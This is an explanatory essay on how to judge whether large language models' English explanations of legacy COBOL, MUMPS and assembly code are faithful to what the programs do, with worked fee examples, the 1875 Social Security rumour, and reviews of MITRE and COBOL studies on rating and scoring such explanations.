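# Checking AI-Written Explanations of Software That Nobody Understands Anymore

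## Old software and the explanations AI writes for it

A legacy system is an old program that an organization still runs even though its authors have left or its documentation is missing or out of date. Banks, insurers, tax offices and utilities depend on such programs for payments, payroll, claims and benefits. Many are written in COBOL, a language from 1959 for processing business records. Their owners now ask large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, to read the old code and explain in English what it does. The models do this quickly and fluently, but an explanation can be plausible, meaning convincing to a reader, without being faithful, meaning true of what the program does. An owner who can no longer read the code has no obvious way to tell whether a plausible explanation is also faithful.

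Organizations disagree about which systems count as legacy. In GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), auditors for the US Congress asked federal agencies how they define the term, and some had no definition. The Department of Defense calls a system legacy when it plans to retire it within three years, so an old program it plans to keep doesn't count. The auditors concluded that nobody knows how much legacy technology the federal government has. They scored 69 candidate systems from 24 agencies and picked the 11 most in need of replacement. Those 11 were between 23 and 60 years old, and eight used outdated programming languages. Both Treasury systems on the list use COBOL and assembly language, which is one step above the machine's own instructions.

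### How the knowledge went missing

*Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (Lei, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes how later programmers typically adapt old code to new business needs and hardware without the original developers, and how their changes obscure the code's original structure and intent. Comments are not always updated to match. The team searched 2,316 small units of code in 14 open-source COBOL projects for comments that correctly explained the code beneath them, and two reviewers agreed on 243. That low yield may reflect missing comments as much as wrong ones, and open-source projects don't represent a bank's code well, but it suggests that owners of old software can't count on finding many accurate comments.

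Most of the people who could fill the gaps have gone. GAO's auditors heard that agencies struggle to hire staff who know COBOL and may have to pay a premium for them. Mark Cresswell of the mainframe software company LzLabs disagreed slightly, telling The Stack, a technology news site, that any decent programmer can learn COBOL. He argued that experience of developing on a mainframe, the large central computer that runs much of this software, is scarce. If he is right, reading the code is only part of understanding the system, since much of what a program does depends on the files and schedules around it.

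An owner who wants to replace a program first has to know what the replacement must keep doing. For a government program, that may include applying decades of law. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for US agencies, says in *Legacy IT Modernization with AI* that a new system must process cases consistently enough to hold up in court. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's new AI tool can write 67-year-old COBOL code* lists reverse-engineering the business logic and data structures first among the tasks in any rewrite. In Woodie's *Global COBOL Growth Spurs Reevaluation of 'Legacy' Assets* (2022), Walter Camp, whose company sells COBOL migrations, estimated that converting a program takes a year and rewriting it takes three or four. The AI company Anthropic argues in *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) that modernization stalled because understanding the old code cost more than rewriting it. That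 claim should be discounted somewhat because Anthropic was selling a remedy.

### How much COBOL is there?

Nobody has counted how many lines of COBOL are in use. The most familiar figure is 220 billion, but its origin is unclear. The Stack credits it to a 2017 Reuters estimate, while Planet Mainframe's *COBOL, the incessant number cruncher* credits it to the research firm Gartner in the 1990s. The Reuters estimate cannot be the origin, because a blog post, *220 Billion Lines of COBOL?* (2009), had already disputed the number. The blogger remembered vendors quoting 30 billion, and compared the larger figure with an insurer's policy and claims software, which ran to a million lines. It would take 220,000 systems of that size to reach 220 billion. The system that processes US student aid applications, in service since 1973, is also about a million lines, according to Fortune (2023).

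The higher figure, 775 to 850 billion lines, at least has a known method. Micro Focus, which sells COBOL compilers, paid a research firm to survey 1,104 people in 49 countries. Respondents estimated how much COBOL their own organizations had and rated their confidence in the estimate; 40% were very confident. The researchers weighted the answers by confidence and scaled them up using estimates of the market's size. The result is therefore only as reliable as both sets of estimates, and Micro Focus had an interest in a large number. Fortune's range of 220 to 800 billion comes from OpenText, which bought Micro Focus in 2023, so it adds no independent support.

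Anthropic and Lei's team both repeat the claim that COBOL handles 95% of ATM transactions. Cobsolete, a blog openly hostile to the language, traces it to a 1997 survey of 421 mainframe users. By its account, the figure meant only that 95% of the mainframe owners who processed card swipes did so on their mainframes. The blog also traces the line counts to a 1995 forecast that repairs for the year 2000 date problem would cost $300 billion, at a dollar a line. Parts of this reconstruction are guesswork too, but both the 95% and the 220 billion figures need a warning. The evidence from particular systems, such as the Treasury's, is much better. A bank with a million-line program that nobody can read has the same problem whichever total is right.

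### Enough COBOL to follow the argument

A COBOL program keeps its data and its instructions in separate parts, called divisions. The instructions are grouped into *paragraphs*, which are named blocks of statements. Another part of the program runs a paragraph with the word PERFORM and the paragraph's name. Lei and colleagues treat paragraphs as equivalent to functions in a modern language such as Java. The comparison is loose because a paragraph has no private variables. Every paragraph reads and writes the same shared data, so what one does may depend on data that another has changed.

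Numbers are usually stored in *fixed-width fields*. The programmer declares each field with a picture of its digits. For example, 9(3)V99 means three whole digits and two decimal digits. The V marks where the decimal point belongs and takes up no storage. This field can hold values from 000.00 to 999.99.

A field's declaration may well be outside the program, in a *copybook*. This is a shared file of source text, typically the layout of a customer or account record, which the compiler pastes into every program that names it. Someone who opens only the program will see the field's name but not its width.

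A *batch job* runs one or more programs in a fixed order over whole files of records, often overnight, with nobody at a screen. The output of one program becomes the input of the next, so a reader may need to know what ran before a given program to know which values can reach it.

### What the models write, and how

In January 2025, the investment bank Morgan Stanley gave its developers DevGen.AI, an in-house tool built on OpenAI's GPT models. It turns COBOL and other old languages into English specifications, which developers use to write new programs. Mike Pizzi, the bank's head of technology, said that within about five months the tool had reviewed nine million lines of code and saved 280,000 hours (Bousquette, 2025, *How Morgan Stanley Tackled One of Coding's Toughest Problems*). That saving, about an hour for every 32 lines, is presumably an estimate of how long developers would have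 taken to read the code by hand. The bank also uses the tool to isolate pieces of old code for regulatory enquiries, where an explanation is useful even if nobody replaces the code.

Pizzi thought the tool was best at writing specifications. In 2025 it was weaker at full translation. It could turn a program in the older language Perl into Python, but the result didn't use Python's features efficiently. American Banker's *Morgan Stanley's Tech Chief Used AI to Crack a Major Coding Problem* reports that by February 2026 the bank had modernized roughly 16 million lines, and newer models had automated parts of the translation. Neither article reports how often the specifications were wrong. That error rate matters because Pizzi's selling point is that *any* developer can work from a specification, including one who can't read the original code and so couldn't notice a mistake in the specification.

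AI laboratories moved into the same market in 2026. Anthropic published its COBOL offer on February 23, and shares in IBM, which makes the mainframes, fell 13%. Thomas (2026), who heads IBM's software business, replied the same day that translating code is different from modernizing a platform. In September the French company Mistral described a project on 40,000 lines of Fortran, another old language, in *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (2026).

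The explanations take several forms. The most detailed are comments on individual lines or blocks of code. Summaries describe what a paragraph of code, a file or a whole system is for. *Business rules* state the policy that the code implements, roughly as a manager might put it, such as "accounts of this type pay this fee." MITRE's researchers also had models produce requirements documents and flow diagrams. A line comment is easy to compare with its line, but a manager could not learn the fee policy from a thousand of them. A manager could learn it from a business rule, but to write one the model has to decide which details to leave out.

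AI can extract business rules from code at a scale that no human team would attempt. BCG's *How GenAI Is Rewriting the Rules of Legacy Tech Modernization* describes a project in which models drafted more than 5,000 rules from over three million lines of code in under three days. Each rule has a link to its source, which lets a checker find the relevant lines at once but does not show that the rule describes them correctly.

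Most systems are too big for a model to read in one go, so the tools work in stages. The pipeline that Lei and colleagues built shows the usual arrangement:

1. **Parsing.** Ordinary software, with no AI in it, extracts the paragraphs, the names of the variables, and a map of which paragraph or file calls which.
2. **Splitting.** The code model, IBM's Granite, could take in 8,192 tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of one). Longer files therefore go in paragraph by paragraph.
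3. **Summarizing.** Granite explains each paragraph under a limit of 75 words. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, then works up from the bottom of the call map, folding the explanation of each called paragraph into that of its caller.
4. **Merging.** The second model combines paragraph explanations into an explanation of the file, and file explanations into one of the whole project.

From the merging stage upward, the model writes from other explanations and is not given the code. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that an error in the explanation of a paragraph will therefore spread to the explanations of the file and the project. Omissions must spread too, because if the 75 words on a paragraph leave out an exception, a model working only from those words cannot restore it.

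Splitting the code has become less necessary since then. *Code Modernisation with Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide to using OpenAI's coding tool on COBOL, recommends a model that accepts 1,050,000 tokens. The average COBOL program, which Lei and colleagues put at 600 lines, fits easily within that limit. But the student aid system has about as many lines as the model accepts tokens, so the largest systems still have to be split.

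### A late fee, explained wrongly

An invented example shows how a plausible explanation can mislead. Suppose a bank's overnight job performs the following paragraph once for each account. The bank's staff call an account late when it is more than 30 days overdue. The first four lines declare the fields and may well be in a copybook.

```
05  BALANCE     PIC 9(7)V99.
05  DAYS-LATE   PIC 9(3).
05  ACCT-TYPE   PIC X(2).
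05  LATE-FEE    PIC 9(3)V99.

SET-LATE-FEE.
    MOVE 0 TO LATE-FEE.
    IF DAYS-LATE > 30
        COMPUTE LATE-FEE = BALANCE * 0.015
    END-IF.
    IF ACCT-TYPE = "07"
        MOVE 25 TO LATE-FEE
    END-IF.
```

The paragraph sets the fee to zero. If the account is more than 30 days late, it sets the fee to 1.5% of the balance. A separate test then sets the fee to 25 for any account of type 07. A model might summarize this as, "Late accounts pay 1.5%; type 07 pays a flat 25 instead." The summary is short and clear, and it sounds like a rule a bank would have, but someone who relied on it would get the following accounts wrong.

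| Account | Fee a reader would expect | Fee the program stores |
|---|---|---|
| Type 07, paid on time | 0.00 | 25.00 |
| Type 01, 45 days late, balance 100,000.00 | 1,500.00 | 500.00 |
| Type 01, 45 days late, balance 1,001.00 | 15.02 | 15.01 |

The first error is about logic. The word "instead" implies that type 07 accounts are charged 25 only when they are late, in place of the 1.5% that other accounts pay. In the code, the second test is outside the first, so every type 07 account is charged 25 on every run, even if the customer has paid on time. Perhaps type 07 was once a product with a standing charge and somebody reused the fee field for it, or perhaps a programmer put the test in the wrong place; the code would be the same in either case.

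The second comes from the width of the field, which holds only three whole digits. On a balance of 100,000 the fee should be 1,500.00, but the field drops the leading 1 and keeps 500.00. The error starts just above a balance of 66,666.66, which produces a fee of 999.99. With one more cent, the fee passes 1,000 and the customer is charged a fee of 0.00.

The third is a difference of one cent. The exact fee on a balance of 1,001.00 is 15.015, and the program cuts off the last digit where most people would round up. Customers will not complain, but a new program that rounds will calculate a different fee from the old one on about half of all late accounts, and someone will have to explain each difference.

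The last two results depend on the compiler, the software that turns COBOL into machine instructions. The loss of surplus decimals is easier to predict than the loss of the leading digit. IBM's *Enterprise COBOL for z/OS 6.3 Language Reference* (2024) specifies that decimals are cut off unless the programmer adds the word ROUNDED, and Micro Focus' *The ROUNDED Phrase* gives the same rule. The leading digit is less certain because this COBOL paragraph has no ON SIZE ERROR clause, which gives instructions for a result that does not fit. Without that clause, IBM's compiler applies its truncation rules and stores what is left, which here is 500.00. But Micro Focus' *The ON SIZE ERROR Phrase and NOT ON SIZE ERROR Phrase* and Fujitsu's *ON SIZE ERROR phrase* both leave the value undefined, so nobody can work out from those manuals what the customer will pay. If the programmer had included the clause,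 the field would have kept its earlier value under all three compilers. That value is zero here, so the largest late accounts would pay nothing unless the clause itself set a fee.

A model that receives only the paragraph has none of this information. Lei and colleagues' pipeline supplies variable names along with each paragraph, but the name LATE-FEE doesn't show that the field can't hold a value above 999.99.

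## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

The wrong summary of the late fee was plausible but not faithful. Both terms come from research on predictive AI models, which people also want explained because they cannot follow them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" in the sense already given and "faithfulness" to mean how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They thought that a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case of all. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real grounds.

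Nobody can observe a language model's reasoning directly. Researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem. An old program is easier to check because it executes definite instructions in a definite order, and an organization that still runs it can give it an input and record the result. For programs, it is therefore good enough that an explanation is true of what the program does, at the level of detail the explanation offers.

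One of Jacovi and Goldberg's rules is that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from those of the model it explains. The rule applies almost unchanged to software. Someone who works out a customer's fee by hand from an explanation should get the fee that the program charges. Getting the right fee isn't always enough, because the explanation may also describe intermediate steps and get those wrong.

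The system being explained here is the COBOL program. Whether the AI model that writes the explanation can also accurately describe its own reasoning is a separate question.

### Claims, coverage and strength

Most long explanations are only partly right, so a checker has to break them into claims. A claim is one statement that the program's behavior could show to be true or false. It is true if no possible run of the program contradicts it. "The program is well organized" is not a claim, because no run could contradict it or confirm it.

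One measure of an explanation is the share of its claims that are true. A writer can inflate this share by adding trivial truths or splitting one truth into three. The share also doesn't reflect what the explanation leaves out, so a second measure is needed for that. This is *coverage*, the share of the program's significant behavior that the explanation mentions. A third measure, *strength*, is how many conceivable behaviors a claim rules out.

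An invented example shows why strength matters. A program gives each of three classes of customer a discount, which must be a whole number from 0 to 9 percent, so there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible discount schemes. The program actually gives retail customers 0%, trade customers 5% and staff 5%.

| Claim | True? | Schemes it rules out | Schemes it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, trade and staff customers each get the discount for their class | Yes | 0 | 1,000 |
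| No class gets more than 5% | Yes | 784 | 216 |
| Retail customers get no discount | Yes | 900 | 100 |
| Retail customers get 0%, trade 5% and staff 5% | Yes | 999 | 1 |
| Retail customers get 0%, trade 5% and staff 6% | No | 999 | 1 |

The claim at the top of the table is true and mentions all three classes. An explanation containing only this claim would score 100% for both truth and coverage, but it would not tell a reader what anybody pays. Sentences like "the program calculates the discount according to the applicable business rules" are common in software documentation and are just as uninformative. An owner who rewards only the share of true claims will get more of these vague sentences. Strong claims are not necessarily true, as the bottom row shows, but they are more useful when they are true, and a checker has more ways to discover when they are false.

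Real programs have too many conceivable behaviors to count, so in practice we judge strength by comparing claims. One claim is stronger than another if it rules out everything the other does and something more. Coverage is harder to measure, because an exact figure requires a complete list of the program's significant behaviors, which the owner of a legacy system doesn't have. Counting how many of the program's paragraphs or IF statements an explanation mentions is a rough substitute, but it gives a trivial check the same weight as a rule that decides somebody's pension. People also have to decide which behaviors are significant. An exception that affects three pensioners a year may matter a great deal if a law protects them.

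Jacovi and Goldberg argued against classifying explanations as either faithful or unfaithful. They reasoned that an explanation loses information because it simplifies, so some input will always expose a difference between it and the model. They called the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked for degrees of faithfulness instead, so that an explanation might be good enough for one task or for one region of the possible inputs.

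Their argument fits explanations that predict a result for every input, but it doesn't quite fit a list of claims, which can be wholly true but leave things out. Limiting an explanation to a region of inputs is still useful for programs, because a false claim about all customers often becomes true when someone adds the range in which it holds.

### Text, running system and intent

A statement about a program may be about its source text, the running system, or the intent behind the program. The same statement can be true of one of these and false of another.

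A model that sees only source code can at best explain it in a way that is faithful to the text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says that many researchers confuse two uses of "faithful", agreement with the model's input and accuracy about a reasoning process. When the input is a COBOL file, the first use means faithfulness to the text. A programmer about to edit the file needs an explanation that is faithful in this sense, but it may still be wrong about what happens when the program runs.

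The running system also includes the compiler and its settings, the stored data, the configuration and the job schedule. In an example from IBM's manual, a statement moves the number 123451 into a small binary field. Under one setting of a compiler option called TRUNC, the compiler cuts the number to the field's declared two digits, leaving 51. Under either of the other settings, the result is -7621, because the compiler keeps the last 16 binary digits and the computer treats the first of those as a minus sign. The statement is the same in every case, so a reader can't determine the result from the statement alone.

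Dates can go wrong in a similar way. COBOL's date functions convert dates into counts of days, and a Micro Focus compiler setting determines whether day 1 is January 1, 1601 or October 15, 1582. If one program stores a day count under one setting and another program reads it under the other, the date will be off by about 18 years. Compilers also have bugs. IBM acknowledged in a fault report, *PH24829*, that the function for converting a date into a number could return incorrect results in some 64-bit programs. An explanation based on the source and the manual would have been wrong about those programs until their owners installed the fix.

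Stored data can have the same effect. IBM's *Migration recommendations to Enterprise COBOL V5 and V6* advises customers to test each application alongside its old version, because some customers had invalid data that gave different results under the newer compilers. The schedule matters too, since a report that "totals the day's payments" may miss some of them if the job that collects late payments runs after it.

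Intent is what the program's programmers or owners wanted it to do. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against grading explanations by comparing them with answers that people supply, because those answers reflect what people think the model *should* do. The same problem arises with programs. An accountant who reads a business rule and thinks "yes, that is how we charge" has compared the explanation with the policy rather than with the program. If the program has a bug, the accountant will mistake an accurate description of it for an error and accept a false description that gives the intended behavior instead.

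Which of the three matters depends on the job, and a good explanation makes clear which one each claim is about. But "faithful" without qualification should mean true of the running system, because that is what charges the customers.

### Why code often cannot answer "why"

Some "why" questions have answers in the code. For example, a customer may have received 5% off because they are on the staff and the program gives staff that discount. A tester can confirm this by changing the customer's class and running the program again.

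Why staff get 5% at all is a different question, because the code and every run of it could be the same whether somebody intended the rate or made a mistake, as with the odd charge on type 07 accounts. A sentence such as "staff get 5% to comply with the 1994 pay agreement" therefore needs to be split into two claims. The program's behavior can settle whether staff get 5%, but not whether the agreement is the reason.

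Names and comments in the code may give hints, but better evidence is usually elsewhere. A ticket from the time of a change may record who asked for it and what problem they had. A law or contract can establish what the program was supposed to do from a given date, and if the program does exactly that, down to some peculiar exception, that requirement is very probably the reason. Former staff may remember reasons that nobody wrote down, although people also invent sensible reasons for old decisions without realizing it.

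Sometimes this evidence is missing too. *Audit Finds Social Security Administration's Employees Did Not Always Document Reasons* (SSA Office of Inspector General, 2026) concerns living people whom the US Social Security Administration (SSA) had recorded as dead. Staff corrected the records but did not always document why. When no document or witness gives the reason, a faithful explanation has to leave the reason unknown. A model can easily write a likely reason instead, and no test of the program will reveal this.

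### How much a convincing explanation proves

When nobody knows the system, the fact that an explanation convinces its readers is weak evidence that it is faithful. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A reader can judge an explanation only against something the reader already knows or goes and finds out.
2. No reader knows in detail what this program does, and nobody has checked.
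3. Readers therefore fall back on general knowledge, such as how banks usually charge fees, and on whether the explanation is clear and consistent.
4. A false explanation can fit general knowledge, and be clear and consistent, nearly as often as a true one.
5. So a convinced reader has learned little about whether the explanation is true.

Finding an explanation convincing is weak evidence that it is faithful if unfaithful explanations are almost as convincing. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of a model's explanations are faithful, and that readers are convinced by 95% of the faithful ones and 90% of the unfaithful ones. An explanation that convinces a reader then has about an 81% chance of being faithful, up from 80%. If readers were convinced by only 10% of the unfaithful ones, the chance would be 97%.

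The argument depends on premise 4, and the evidence for it is indirect. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two 2026 studies, by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, which showed that people often find a model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even when the answer is wrong. Explaining a COBOL program is a different task, but I see no reason to expect readers to judge explanations better when they don't know the code. They may do worse, because old programs are full of odd exceptions, and a true account of an exception can sound less likely than a false account that leaves it out.

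Jacovi and Goldberg go further and hold that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who understood the model would not need the explanation. That is too strong for programs. Someone who could never explain a million lines of COBOL may be able to read twenty of them and check one claim. For that claim, premise 2 is no longer true, and the reader has evidence from the check itself, not from how convincing the explanation was.

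An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, and their results would improve, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Similarly, AI explanations can save a bank's developers hours of work without being true.

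A capable model's fluent explanation can contain real information, but fluency alone is not enough reason to believe it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations of its own decisions helped other models predict its behavior. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best-performing models, they corrected about a third of the predictions that had been wrong and left the rest wrong. It took testing these predictions to show that the explanations were informative.

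The reason to trust a capable model is its track record. The fluency of an explanation adds little, since the model's false explanations are just as fluent as its true ones. A track record has to come from programs that somebody understands, and it may not carry over to a bank's private code. Even if 99% of the rules were true, a set of 5,000, about as many as models drafted in BCG's project, would still include 50 false ones that reviewers couldn't identify from the wording alone.

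### The 150-year-olds in the Social Security records

A public dispute in 2025 involved two plausible explanations of an old system. On February 11, Elon Musk, whose Department of Government Efficiency was looking for waste in US agencies, described what his team had found at Social Security: "We've got people in there that are 150 years old" (Jacobson, 2025, *Are 150-year-old Americans receiving Social Security checks, as Elon Musk said?*). He did not directly say that the agency was paying them, but Thompson (2025), in *1875 Social Security rumor*, thought Musk almost certainly wanted listeners to infer it.

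A reply that spread quickly online claimed that COBOL has no special type for dates, so the system counts them from May 20, 1875, when an international treaty on the metre was signed in Paris. A missing birth date would then default to 1875, and the person would appear to be 150 years old. FlowingData (2025) quoted a version from WIRED, Fortune (2025) repeated the default of more than 150 years as fact, and experts told Jacobson that the explanation was plausible. It was plausible in that it fit what people already believed about old government computers, much as the fraud story fit what other people believed about government spending.

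The reply was also a strong claim. If missing birth dates turned into 1875, the database would contain many people born in that year, and anyone with the data could look for them without reading any COBOL. Musk posted a table of ages on February 17. It listed 3.9 million people in their 130s with no recorded death, 3.5 million in their 140s and 1.3 million in their 150s. Someone born on May 20, 1875 was still 149 that February, so the excess should have been among people in their 140s, but that group was smaller than the group in their 130s.

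Ten-year groups could hide a small cluster at a single birth year, so iter.ca's *There is no 1875 epoch* used a public file based on 1% of all Social Security numbers. A graph of the birth years in that file has no spike at 1875. Compson (2011), in *The 2006 Earnings Public-Use Microdata File*, describes how the agency prepared the file. The sample originally included 5,935 people with birth years before 1870 and thousands with no birth year. Compson did find a false spike, similar to what people who suspected a bad default had in mind, but it was at 1900 and in a different file from the one they suspected. A coding error had given that year to many people, including 3,464 for whom the agency's master file had no birth year.

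The COBOL manuals are also evidence against the 1875 story, though weaker evidence. The functions in IBM's *Format of arguments and return values for date and time intrinsic functions* count days from December 31, 1600. Thompson found 1875 in the 2016 edition of the international standard for writing dates, but only as a reference point for the calendar. So COBOL itself doesn't supply the date. The manuals can't rule out a default written by a programmer at the agency, but the missing spike is evidence against that too.

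Musk's figures appeared to come from the Numident, which holds basic information on every Social Security number ever issued, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. It is not a list of people receiving benefits. SSA Office of Inspector General's *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (2023) had already found 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier with no death on their Numident record, 10.9 million of them born before 1900. Only about 44,000 of the 18.9 million were receiving payments. Most of those 44,000 may well have been alive, since the Census Bureau estimated that 86,000 people aged 100 or more were living in the United States. The auditors believed that most of the others had died decades ago, before deaths were reported electronically, and that the agency had never received or recorded the information.

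Musk's literal statement was therefore true of the Numident, but the inference that the agency was paying all these people was false. The gaps were still a real weakness, which an explanation that blamed everything on a quirk of COBOL would have hidden. In tax years 2016 to 2020, employers and individuals reported $8.5 billion of earnings under 139,211 Social Security numbers belonging to people aged 100 or more. Jacobson also mentions a separate audit that found $298 million in payments to about 24,000 beneficiaries after their deaths.

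The agency had known about the gaps since at least 2015, when SSA Office of Inspector General's *Numberholders Age 112 or Older Who Did Not Have a Death Entry* counted 6.5 million. It then considered adding presumed deaths but decided against it because its staff estimated the cost at $5.5 million to $9.7 million, saw little benefit to the agency, and believed that they would need a new regulation. They also worried about releasing the personal information of people who were still alive. These reasons are recorded in a 2015 agency report and the 2023 audit, and someone could explain every line of the agency's COBOL perfectly without coming across them.

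The Social Security Administration has since changed course, announcing in *Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files* (October 2026) that it had added 17 million dates of death. An account of the Numident that was faithful in 2023 is now badly out of date, even if nobody has changed the code.

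## How AI explanations of code go wrong

Models make several kinds of error when they explain code, and a check that catches one kind can miss another. This table gives an invented example of each, based on the bank's late-fee job.

| Kind of error | What the program does | What the explanation claims |
|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | Stores the fee in the account record | The program stores the fee and emails the customer |
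| Wrong condition | Charges accounts more than 30 days late | Accounts 30 or more days late pay the fee |
| Omitted branch or error handling | Charges 1.5%, but skips any account whose record it cannot read | Every late account pays 1.5% |
| Misread control flow | Runs a paragraph that waives small fees, then prints the notice | The program calculates the fee and prints the notice |
| Guess from a name | Puts a standing charge in the field LATE-FEE | Type 07 customers pay 25 for being late |

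Researchers often call invented details *hallucinations*, though some use the word for any false statement. An omission lowers an explanation's coverage and may also make a claim false. In the table, for example, the word "every" makes the claim false because the program skips some accounts.

Control flow in COBOL is easy to misread. The statement PERFORM SET-LATE-FEE THRU PRINT-NOTICE runs those two paragraphs and everything between them in the file. If somebody inserted a paragraph called WAIVE-SMALL-FEE between them, the program runs it even though the statement doesn't name it. A paragraph that no PERFORM controls runs on into the next one. Lei and colleagues built their map of calls from PERFORM and GO TO statements, so it would not show one paragraph running on into the next.

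*On the Quality of AI-Generated Source Code Comments* (Guelman, Leal and colleagues, 2026) compared comments that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote for 415 pieces of Java code with the developers' own. The model described one piece of code as replacing all the values in a table, when it only reported an error. Another, called setFixedInput, stored a setting that controls what happens when the program meets an unknown key. The model wrote that the setting controls "whether the input for this method is fixed", which only restates the name. It had received just three lines of code and had little except the name to go on, but it could have written that the purpose was unknown.

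Two of the researchers rated 2.7% of these comments as entirely wrong, 17.1% as needing significant revision, 21.4% as needing minor changes, and the rest as at least as good as the originals. GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, so these rates are out of date. But a newer model that sees only those three lines will still have to guess or report that it lacks the information.

### MITRE's test on MUMPS and assembly

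*Leveraging LLMs for Legacy Code Modernization* (Diggs, Doyle and colleagues, 2024), an early MITRE test on old languages, used two sets of public code. One was 5,107 lines of MUMPS, a 1960s language for managing patient records, from the US Veterans Health Administration's health record system. The other was 13,344 lines of IBM mainframe assembly from a file manager that Walmart published.

The team first asked models to add comments to the code, but the models often rewrote the code as well. MUMPS programmers may put five or six statements on one line, and a model would split these into separate lines and comment on each. The researchers therefore replaced every developer comment with a placeholder with its own random identifier. They asked the model to return only a list of identifiers and their comments, so that it would not rewrite the code. If the model skipped a placeholder, they ran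 the model again.

One study tested Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and Mixtral. Four reviewers who knew MUMPS and five mainframe specialists rated samples of the models' comments and the developers' original comments. They scored each comment from 1 to 4 on how true, readable, complete and useful it was, and it didn't have to match one correct wording. The reviewers gave 5,361 sets of ratings, and the paper reports the averages out of 10.

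| Scale | MUMPS | Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| True | GPT-4 Turbo 9.1 | Llama 3 6.53; developers' comments 7.31 |
| Readable | All four models above the developers | GPT-4 Turbo 7.65; Llama 3 7.28 |
| Complete | Claude and GPT-4 Turbo above 7 | No model above 7 |
| Useful | Only Claude above 7 | No model above 7 |

The truth score of 9.1 is an average of ratings, in which a "mostly true" comment earns 3 points out of 4, so it does not mean that 91% of the comments were true. A count of false claims would be more useful to an owner who plans to rely on individual claims.

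The models did worse on assembly, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the specialists disagreed about which assembly comments were good. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the assembly specialists scored between 0.12 and 0.22, compared with 0.65 to 0.89 for the MUMPS reviewers. The low truth score for the developers' own assembly comments could mean that the comments were wrong, or that even people with decades of experience found them hard to judge.

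The test may also have been easier than explaining a private, undocumented system such as a bank's. Models commented only where a developer had already left a comment, about once every 22 lines in the MUMPS code. Both sets of code were public, so the models may have seen the original comments in training.

### Why similar wording proves little

Expert ratings are slow and expensive, so Diggs and colleagues tested whether automatic scores could predict them. Two of the scores, BLEU and ROUGE, come from research on machine translation and summarization. Both compare a generated text with a *reference*, a text that a person wrote for the same purpose.

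BLEU and ROUGE score a generated text by comparing it with a reference text, without using the program. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, BLEU measures what share of those in the generated text also appear in the reference. It multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root, and penalizes a text that is shorter than the reference. ROUGE measures what share of the reference's words or sequences appear in the generated text.

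Suppose the developer's comment was "Add the fee if the account is more than 30 days late." The scores for two possible AI comments would be:

| AI comment | True? | BLEU | ROUGE, single words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the fee if the account is less than 30 days late | No | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Charges accounts over 30 days overdue a penalty | Yes | 0 | 0.17 |

The false comment differs from the reference by one word, so it scores highly on both. The true comment gets a BLEU score of zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. Some versions of BLEU adjust the formula to avoid an exact zero, but the true comment would still score far lower than the false one.

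In MITRE's data, neither BLEU nor ROUGE had a correlation above 0.16 with any of the expert ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The best score reached a correlation of 0.34, with usefulness on MUMPS. It used another AI model to turn each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists. Measures of code complexity did no better, with correlations no stronger than 0.25 in either direction. The reviewers' disagreement could explain the weak results on assembly, since no score can predict ratings that are mostly noise. But the MUMPS reviewers agreed fairly well, and the scores still predicted their ratings poorly.

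Guelman and colleagues found that BLEU scores fell slightly as their own ratings rose, with a correlation of -0.28. The comments they thought better than the originals had unusually low BLEU scores, probably because the useful additions used words that the originals lacked. A version of ROUGE that measures the longest sequence of shared words, allowing gaps, matched their ratings better, with a correlation of 0.49. That may be good enough to compare two tools over thousands of comments, but it can't show which comments are false. It also requires reliable reference comments, which the owner of a legacy system usually doesn't have.

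### The COBOL study found more omissions than inventions

The COBOL study by Lei and colleagues also used developers' comments as its ground truth, the correct answers for grading a model. The researchers kept 168 comments on files and 11 project descriptions, in addition to the 243 paragraph comments that two reviewers had confirmed. They compared their two-model pipeline, which they call "multi-agent", with a baseline in which Granite explained the code without the extra information about names and calls.

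For paragraphs, the pipeline's explanations were slightly closer to the developers' wording than the baseline's. A score that counts synonyms as matches rose from 0.134 to 0.151, and one that compares sequences of characters rose from 0.199 to 0.236. A third score, for similarity of meaning, barely changed. GPT-4o, used as a judge, gave the pipeline an average of 6.01 out of 10 and the baseline 5.57. Supplying context therefore seems to help slightly.

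A manual check of 54 of the explanations was more informative. Two of the researchers scored each one on how much of the developer's comment it included and on whether it described the code correctly. Correctness averaged 0.995 out of 1, as it would if a single explanation had lost a quarter of a point. Inclusion averaged only 0.773. At least half of the explanations included everything in the comment, so the others must have included only about half of it on average.

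The explanations were compared with developers' comments, not with everything the program does, so a model wasn't penalized for leaving out an exception that the developer had also left out. The typical comment was only 10 words long, while an explanation could have up to 75 at the first stage. The true share of significant behavior that the explanations omitted is unknown, and it could be much larger than 23%.

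The correctness score may also be too high. The researchers tested only paragraphs whose comments they had been able to confirm, about a tenth of those they examined, and these may well be easier to understand than the rest. The graders also judged the explanations by reading them, which makes it easy to miss errors that show up only when someone checks a field's width or tries an unusual input.

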